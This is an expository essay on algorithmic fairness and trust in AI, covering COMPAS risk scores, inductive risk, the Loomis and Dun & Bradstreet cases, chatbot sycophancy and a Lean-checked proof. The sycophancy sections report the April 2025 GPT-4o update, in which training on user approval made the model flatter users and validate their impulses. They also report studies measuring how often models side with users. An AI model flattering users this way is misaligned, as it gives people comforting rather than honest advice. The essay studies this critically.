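ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests. In 2016 it published the results for 7,214 defendants whom it could follow for two years. It counted any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend. A false positive is someone who scored above 4 but had no new arrest, and a false negative is someone who scored 4 or below and had a new arrest. The table comes from ProPublica's counts.

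| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Share the program classified correctly | 64% | 67% |
| False positives, as a share of people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negatives, as a share of people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrests, as a share of people with higher scores | 63% | 59% |

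Among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

Northpointe replied that the last row was the right test, and that by this test a higher score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the same data and found that this held for every cutoff between low and high risk from 4 upwards. She also found that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often, which means the scores were roughly calibrated by race.

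ProPublica and Northpointe were answering different questions. A judge knows the score and wants to know the chance of a new crime, which the last row measures. A defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to rate him a risk anyway, which is the false positive rate.

### Why both could be right

Chouldechova shows how the measures are connected:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

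- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with higher scores who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders to whom the program gives a low score.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders to whom it gives a higher score.

The equation follows from counting. A share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group receives higher scores and reoffends. For each of these people, (1 − PPV)/PPV others receive higher scores but do not reoffend. These others are the false positives, and the false positive rate is their share of the group divided by 1 − *p*, the share who do not reoffend.

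Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 600 people. Half of the people in group A reoffend, and 40 per cent of those in group B do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Of these, people with higher scores | 195 | 156 |
| People who do not reoffend | 300 | 360 |
| Of these, people with higher scores | 130 | 104 |
| PPV | 195/325 = 60% | 156/260 = 60% |
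| False positive rate | 130/300 = 43% | 104/360 = 29% |

People with a higher score reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who do not reoffend are much more likely to get a higher score if they are in group A. As long as the base rates differ, a program that makes some false positives cannot have the same PPV, false negative rate and false positive rate in both groups. Chouldechova cites a similar proof by Kleinberg and colleagues for scores that are not divided into high and low.

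The equation shows that some imbalance was unavoidable, but a designer can still choose which measures differ between the groups. To bring the false positive rate for black defendants down to the rate for white ones while keeping the PPVs equal, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders instead of 28 per cent. Chouldechova suggests it may sometimes be better to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. But a court that used different cutoffs would treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which many people would also consider unfair.

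How much the imbalance matters depends on what a high score leads to. If a high score added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who were not going to reoffend, black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants (12 months multiplied by the difference between the two false positive rates). If a high score instead brought a place in a useful treatment programme, white defendants would have more reason to complain, because COMPAS more often overlooks white defendants who need treatment.

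The base rates are uncertain. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in the samples ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. A deeper problem is that the records show arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in two groups reoffend, but police catch five out of six reoffenders in one group and two out of three in the other. The records will show base rates of 50 and 40 per cent, as in the example above, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

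### Which mistakes are worse

COMPAS classified similar shares of black and white defendants correctly, so a judge who knew only its accuracy would not have known that its mistakes differed between the two groups. She also could not have used its accuracy to decide whether it is worse to detain someone harmless or to release someone who will reoffend.

Among all 7,214 defendants, COMPAS produced 1,282 false positives and 1,216 false negatives. The next table compares the total harm from mistakes when following COMPAS, treating everyone as higher risk, or treating no one as higher risk. Each mistake of the less serious kind counts as 1 unit of harm.

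| Which mistake is worse | Follow COMPAS | Treat everyone as higher risk | Treat no one as higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are equally bad | 2,498 | 3,963 | 3,251 |
| A false negative is 2.6 times as bad | 4,444 | 3,963 | 8,453 |
| A false positive is 10 times as bad | 14,036 | 39,630 | 3,251 |

The figure of 2.6 is the lowest estimate Chouldechova cites, and the highest is more than 15. The ratio in the last row comes from the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, although he was writing about convictions.

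Of these three policies, following COMPAS is best only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a false negative is 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold for treating someone as a higher risk is a 1/3.6, or 28 per cent, chance of a new arrest. Even defendants with low scores were above that threshold as a group, since 31 per cent of them had a new arrest. This doesn't justify jailing everyone, because the totals count an arrest for shoplifting the same as one for armed robbery. But a judge who treats defendants as dangerous once they score 5 is using a cutoff the company chose, and is therefore weighing one mistake against the other, perhaps without realising it.

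Even if the score were calibrated and a judge knew that a defendant had exactly a 40 per cent chance of a new arrest, she would still have to decide whether that was high enough to detain him.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long debated whether experts can leave such choices to others. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make ethical judgements as part of their work. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel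 later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends the argument to decisions scientists make before they reach a conclusion, such as how to run a test or classify data. To find out whether a chemical such as dioxin causes cancer, researchers compare exposed animals with unexposed ones. They must decide how large a difference in cancer rates to count as significant. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms about harmless chemicals but misses more harmful ones. Researchers can reduce both errors only with a better test, such as one that uses more animals.

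Douglas thinks values help determine how much evidence is enough, but are not evidence themselves. A manufacturer's wish that a chemical were safe gives nobody a reason to believe that it is. She also thinks scientists, like everyone else, have a responsibility to consider the harm their errors could foreseeably do.

### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. The probability that the whole batch is safe may be high enough for a vet to vaccinate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to vaccinate children. Accepting or rejecting the batch would give one of them the wrong answer, whereas reporting the probability lets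 each weigh the risks. Hurricane forecasters do this when they report the same 30 per cent chance of damaging winds to a port and a household.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and so has judged the evidence for that figure to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view does not resemble ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

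The dispute continues. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. He also defends Isaac Levi's objection that the argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, a distinction close to the one between belief and acceptance. Katie Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for experts who advise policymakers, partly by reconsidering the form in which they have to report their results.

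If the COMPAS report gave the percentage of people with the defendant's score who were arrested again within two years, a judge could compare that figure with her own threshold without needing the labels "low", "medium" and "high". Following Jeffrey's advice would therefore remove the company's cutoffs from her decision.

Giving the judge a percentage would still leave the company to choose what to predict. She would get the probability of a new offence of any kind within two years, even if she mainly wanted to know whether the defendant would hurt someone. The separate score for violence does not solve this problem, because ProPublica found that only 20 per cent of the people predicted to reoffend violently did so. And because researchers check the scores against arrests, she would need to know how often police catch people like this defendant to turn the percentage into the probability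 of a crime.

Reporting separate probabilities for different kinds of crime would help, but someone would still have to decide which outcomes to count. ProPublica had to make similar choices in its analysis. It left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, and it treated medium scores as predictions of reoffending. When it counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives, rather than twice as likely.

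Jeffrey's reply therefore works for the cutoffs but not for the target. Douglas objects that experts take many risks of error at early stages, and the people making public decisions never see them. A judge who receives a single number cannot undo these choices, so before accepting it she needs to ask what it predicts and whether that is what she has to decide.

### A secret formula in a Wisconsin court

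Eric Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS in his sentencing. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its risk scores. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment.

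Northpointe treated the COMPAS formula as a trade secret and did not reveal how it weighed the facts about a defendant. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check the accuracy of the information used to sentence him. He also objected that the score was based on how groups of people behave and that it took his sex into account.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal in July 2016. The justices pointed out that the report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times police had arrested him, and that he could check these and dispute the score. They accepted the use of sex because ignoring it would make the scores less accurate for both men and women. ProPublica's figures support this reasoning. Among defendants rated high risk in Broward County, about 61 per cent of men reoffended within two years but only 48 per cent of women. Northpointe offered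 a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

The court did set limits. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. They may consider a score when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it must not settle the matter. The report must also warn judges about five problems:

- The company has kept the formula secret.
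- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.
- The company developed it to help corrections staff manage offenders, not to help judges sentence them.

These warnings give a judge reasons to be careful, but no guidance on how far to discount a particular score. The right to check the answers is limited too. A defendant can spot a wrong number of arrests on the form, but he has no way to find out if the program gives that number the wrong weight. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, a study that used public data to infer parts of the formula, suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed.

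The sentencing judge later said that the score had only corroborated the other evidence and that the sentence would have been the same without it. But COMPAS risk scores are based largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered, so the score's agreement with the judge was weak support for the judge's view.

Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it for the sentence they impose. That distinction is hard to apply, since any factor a judge considers can change the outcome of a close case. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about it.

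With a readable model, like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia, Loomis could have seen how much each fact about him counted, and the judge could have seen how much of the score merely repeated Loomis's record. But neither could have learned from the model how to weigh the risk of a needless year in prison against the risk of a crime that the year might have prevented.

### What the person affected is entitled to know

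Loomis was not the user of the score, but the result affected him. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people in his position have a moral right to an explanation. She bases this right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot simply leave. People who understand the rules can plan to meet them, and can challenge a decision that applies them wrongly or rests on a bad rule. Even a very accurate system does not serve this interest if it leaves people unable to do either.

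Explanations may expose trade secrets or help people game the system, but Vredenburgh thinks these drawbacks are tolerable. The danger of gaming is small when a score depends mainly on past arrests, because a defendant cannot change those, though he can still dispute how much they should count.

European law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

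In February 2025 the court ruled that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must faithfully describe the assessment that led to the refusal, not how the company could have reached a good score.

She must also be able to understand the explanation. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

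Dun & Bradstreet, like Northpointe, had claimed trade secrecy. The court ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore did not permit an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. In the Loomis case, by contrast, neither the defendant nor the judges saw the formula.

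The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, although the court interprets this broadly. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the court held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. A judge who treats a risk score as one factor among many would probably fall outside this rule.

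Knowing which data would have changed the result also does not show that those data should count. If CK learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she could still object that her address is a poor guide to whether she pays her bills. She might also ask why the operator set its cutoff where it did. With a stricter cutoff, the operator has fewer unpaid bills but refuses more people who would have paid.

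## Chatbots that agree with their users

Companies train chatbots partly on whether people like the answers, so users help shape a chatbot's standards, whereas the company behind a risk score chooses its cutoffs before anyone uses it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that people had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with its users too readily, praises them too much or approves of whatever they do.

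### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, among other things.

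Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy. This example, with invented numbers, illustrates how this can happen. A user plans to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9.

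| Weight of main signal | Weight of approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

A developer who tests one change that shifts the weights by 0.1 will find that training still favours the candid answer, but after a second such change it favours the flattering one.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company says the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

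Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and a small number of users who were given it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the fault, because it measured approval, which the update had trained the model to win. The pneumonia researchers' held-out test had a similar weakness, since its patients had received the same care as those in the training data. A thumbs-up also comes too early to show whether advice was good. The man with the restaurant plan can give one long before he knows what will happen to his savings.

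### How flattery affects judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all these writers to be in the wrong, but the models approved of their actions in 51 per cent of cases on average.

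The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. One version of the model endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of those actions. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

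Two experiments with imagined conflicts had larger effects. In one, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI system, but the flattery influenced their judgement about as much. Being generally wary of AI therefore seems to offer little protection against flattery.

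Nobody had independently judged who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiments therefore show that flattering advice has different effects from critical advice, but not that it is worse than no advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared discussing a decision with an AI model to getting no advice. The 1,500 participants made decisions about investing, forecasting, sharing money and similar matters. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the decision with the model. The model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, the discussions brought people with opposite leanings closer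 together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen.

The model's advice brought users' opinions closer together and slightly improved their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. The accuracy gain matters because people can agree more without making better decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the advice and allow for its usual slant. When the researchers made the model more sycophantic, opinions converged less, but they ended up no further apart than without advice.

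These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, since flattering advice can be better than no advice but worse than candid advice. Flattery may also do more harm in a quarrel than in an investment decision, because in a quarrel the model has only one side's account and few independent facts to add.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how such advice can mislead even a user who reasons well. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an employee is careless. If he is, all his reports contain mistakes, and if he isn't, half do. She asks an AI assistant for four of his reports, and all four contain mistakes. If the assistant picked them at random, the chance that he is careless is now about 94 per cent (odds of 16 to 1). But if it looked for reports that fitted her suspicion, it would have found four either way, so she should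 still think the chance is 50 per cent. Her error is failing to ask how the assistant chose the reports.

### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran several tests on one model, GPT-5.4-mini, under different instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. In another, the researchers gave the model each side of 1,591 quarrels in turn and counted how often it told both people that they were not to blame.

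| Instructions | Correct on a general knowledge test | Correct after pressure | Told both sides they were not to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53% | 82% | 19% |
| None | 54% | 60% | 25% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 54% | 45% | 41% |
| Put agreement first | 54% | 9% | 63% |

The first column of results hardly varies, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished the four versions. A user can run the test in the last column herself by describing her quarrel again from the other person's point of view. If the chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, its verdict is not evidence of who was right. ChatGPT's assurance that the *Varghese* case existed was worthless as evidence for the same reason.

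Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss political questions with one of the four versions. The version that put accuracy first got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. It scored 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. A developer who relied on such ratings would reject the version that best stuck to correct answers. However, the researchers measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and people may have disliked that version's tone more than its disagreement.

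The two most agreeable versions also got no better ratings than the one without special instructions, and participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study found the more sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable. If these results are typical, users' approval will discourage companies from making chatbots much more flattering than they are now, but it won't encourage them to make chatbots candid.

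### Pleasing users and serving them

A user may like an answer that doesn't help her with what she has reason to want, including what she would want if she knew more. Her approval is useful evidence that an answer helps her when she can judge the result immediately, as with a clearer draft of an email. It is poor evidence when she asks whether she treated a friend badly, because she may prefer the wrong answer.

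A company that makes its chatbot more candid, even though users rate it somewhat lower, can appeal to its users' own standards rather than claim to know what is good for them. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they wanted from AI. But users do not always need candour. Someone who has just lost a parent, for example, may have good reason to want comfort.

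After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure because users have had time to see how the advice turned out. But a man may stay satisfied with a chatbot that told him he had nothing to apologise for if he never learns that failing to apologise lost him a friend. His satisfaction also doesn't reflect the friend's interest in the apology. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the further harm named in its title among people who repeatedly discuss personal dilemmas with such systems.

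### Evidence about the assistant and its developer

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google, 2024) argues that users should trust an AI assistant only if they have evidence that both the assistant and its developer are competent and aligned.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It fits the user's values and interests |
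| Developer | It has the skill to build such an assistant | It has the motives and commitments to build one that fits the user's values and interests |

A competent assistant can still fail its user. In one example, an assistant books holidays efficiently but favours airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. The user thinks of it as a trusted friend and doesn't know about the payments. GPT-4o's flattery of users was mainly a failure of alignment and of OpenAI's ability to detect the problem, since the company did not intend it. But OpenAI's interests may have made the flattery easier to miss, because people who like a chatbot tend to come back.

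Manzini and colleagues want evidence from three levels. The first is the assistant's design, including studies of how it affects the people who use it. Developers cannot foresee every use, so the second is company practice, such as internal testers independent of the people building the assistant and public claims precise enough that others could prove them wrong. Companies also have commercial reasons to overlook problems, so the third is outside governance, including auditors, regulators and ways for users to seek redress.

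ChatGPT's users had little of this evidence in April 2025. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it explained too little about them in its release notes. Users' own good experiences with ChatGPT were weak evidence of alignment, because OpenAI had trained the model to give people experiences they would rate highly. The company has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users go well. This promise belongs to the second level, and users need outsiders at the third to tell them whether OpenAI keeps it.

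The standard is too demanding for minor uses, such as asking for a synonym. It also doesn't settle whose values an assistant should fit when a user's wishes would harm the user or someone else, a question Manzini and colleagues raise.

### Trustworthiness without motives

The philosophers who object to talk of trusting AI would say that people can only rely on an assistant, since it has no motives. Manzini and colleagues reply that a user can trust a machine indirectly, by trusting the people who made it. This reply suits the GPT-4o case, in which a company with motives and responsibilities decided to release the update. Manzini and colleagues also argue that AI systems are too unpredictable for the word "reliance" to fit, but this argument is weak, since people rely on the weather, which is unpredictable too.

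Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that a machine can be trustworthy without motives. On their account, a trustworthy machine is one strongly disposed to meet its obligations, which come from its functions. Some functions come from what the designers intended, and others come from history. Hearts exist because pumping blood benefited our ancestors, so a heart that does not pump properly is malfunctioning, even though nobody designed it.

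When a system's historical function conflicts with its design, the historical function takes priority. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer detection program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as designed, but it is not trustworthy, because such programs exist to find tumours. Their account also explains why some systems should give people explanations and others may not have to. People need to know why a credit scoring system led a bank to refuse them a mortgage, so that they can improve their score. A program that makes complicated diagnoses need not explain them to patients, who might understand little of the explanation.

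Flattery is a difficult case for this view. People keep using chatbots partly because chatbots please them. If that history gives chatbots their function, the April version of GPT-4o performed that function well and was trustworthy. Simion and Kelp could answer that a historical function has to benefit people, as the heart's does, and that flattery doesn't. But to apply their account, we would already have to know what benefits users. OpenAI made the mistake of judging that by what users liked.

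Philosophers who speak only of reliance face the same difficulty, because a chatbot can be very reliable at pleasing people. Either way, a user has to ask what she is relying on the system to do.

### Advisers who share a user's reasons

An AI adviser can share a user's conclusion or the values behind it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* separates the two in an experiment with 121 people from the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and chose which adviser they would want to ask.

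In one dilemma, the user has to choose between going to a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The table shows the replies for a participant who cares more about helping the people close to her than about achievement. The last column gives the results for all eight dilemmas.

| What the adviser shares with the participant | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
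| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about Maya | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and improves your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home and prepare | Caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser used the participant's own values to argue against the decision that the researchers had inferred from her questionnaire. The researchers did not ask what she would decide, so some participants may have chosen this adviser because they agreed with its advice. The result therefore may not actually conflict with the evidence that people like agreement.

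In the next part, participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. They chose which adviser they would consult, which they would let draft a message and which they would let act for them, and they could also choose none. Across these tasks, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the adviser that shared only reasons towards the one that shared everything. No adviser had a clear lead any more, either across all the new tasks or in the choice of which would act for participants.

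Participants refused every adviser in 12 per cent of choices about consulting, 27 per cent about drafting and 38 per cent about acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable, because both used the same six situations, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. Participants whose values differed more in strength were more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. All the choices were hypothetical, so they do not show what people would do with a real assistant.

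These figures measure participants' preferences, not whether they had good reason to accept the advice. In every dilemma, the adviser that shared only reasons opposed the decision that the participant's values favoured. Its verdict was therefore as predictable as a flatterer's and did not indicate which option was better. It could still offer an argument that the participant might not have considered and could weigh for herself.

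### Systems that reason as their users do

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should learn to build systems that reason as their users would with enough time and information, and that report this reasoning faithfully. They do not think such systems are always best, but suspect that some people will let only these systems make high-stakes decisions for them.

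In one survey, 150 Americans considered three hypothetical systems with equal accuracy. One could not explain itself accurately, one explained an unfamiliar way of reasoning, and one reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". A clear majority preferred the third in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, people were more likely to have no preference. The survey is weaker evidence about systems that reason like their users, because most people probably reason less well than a thoughtful, informed person.

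The main objection is that a system that shares a user's way of thinking may also share her errors. Suppose a doctor and a system are each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 64 times out of 68, or 94 per cent of the time. If the system copies her reasoning perfectly, they always agree and are right only 80 per cent of the time, so its agreement gives her no new evidence, even though it will reassure her.

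Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar reasoning can catch errors that people miss. Whether this matters more than having the system reason like its user depends on what the system is used for. A doctor who lets a system decide who receives a kidney may want it to decide as she would when calm and rested. If she asks it for a second opinion, she needs it to differ from her in ways that could expose a mistake. A good adviser could share her view of what matters, such as urgency or fairness, while examining the medical facts independently. That would protect her from factual errors but not from errors in her values.

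### Accepting moral advice on authority

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should accept a moral judgement simply because someone else makes it. Alison Hills argues that a person who has merely heard that an act is wrong may know that it is wrong without understanding why. Such a person may be unable to explain the judgement to others or to judge the next case alone. Keswani and colleagues mention a similar concern about machines, that some users want a system to act for what those users regard as the right ethical reasons. Paulina Sliwa defends moral advice because people often have good reason to seek it, for example when self-interest clouds their judgement.

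Sliwa's view supports asking a wise friend about a quarrel, but a chatbot's authority is harder to establish. No later event proves that someone owed an apology, in the way that a storm's actual path shows whether a forecast was right. A user can compare a chatbot's past verdicts with her own considered judgements, but if the chatbot agrees with her, its verdicts will match hers even when they are wrong. The opinions of people she respects are a better check, especially if they have heard both sides.

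A chatbot's criticism can still be worth more than its approval. The models tested by Cheng and colleagues approved of 51 per cent of the people whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Suppose that such a model would approve of 90 per cent of people who were in the right (an invented figure), and that a user is equally likely to belong to either group. If it approves of what she did, the probability that she was in the right is

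0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) = 0.64.

If it objects, the probability that she was in the wrong is

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.10) = 0.83.

The stakes are often another reason to listen to the criticism, because an unnecessary apology usually does little harm and a missing one can end a friendship. She may have good reason to apologise on the chatbot's word alone, even if she does not yet see what she did wrong. But if the chatbot points out that she cancelled on her friend twice at the last minute, she can check this against her own memory. Her reason to apologise is then what she did, and she no longer needs to rely on the chatbot.

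## The Riemann hypothesis proof, checked before it was explained

Mathematicians accepted a famous result from an AI model without relying on the model's word or following its argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no paper to explain the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its library Mathlib announced their "full confidence" that the proof was correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) notes that no human had read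 the proof through.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when *s* is greater than 1 and can be extended to all other complex numbers except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis says that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. For example, a standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below one million. The actual number is 78,498, and the hypothesis guarantees that the formula is off by less than 550. Maier adds that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong.

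### What Lean's kernel does

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could check one by hand in theory, but people generally use a computer because there are so many steps. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. Other parts of Lean help people write proofs, and mistakes in those parts do little harm as long as the kernel checks the finished steps.

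Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2*k* and 2*m*, the proof has to supply a number that gives their sum when doubled. That number is *k* + *m*, and the kernel confirms that 2*k* + 2*m* = 2(*k* + *m*). If the proof supplied *k* × *m* instead, the kernel would reject it, however convincing the author's comments were. The kernel applies the same check whether the author is a professor, a student or a language model.

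### The four checks

Passing the kernel's check is not enough on its own. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained the reason in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which he posted on his blog, Xena, eight days before Alpöge's release. He listed four questions to ask about Lean code, especially when an AI system wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities used his questions as their criteria.

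**Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean?** This check rules out a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove that version, but a different mistake could replace a hard theorem with an easy one.

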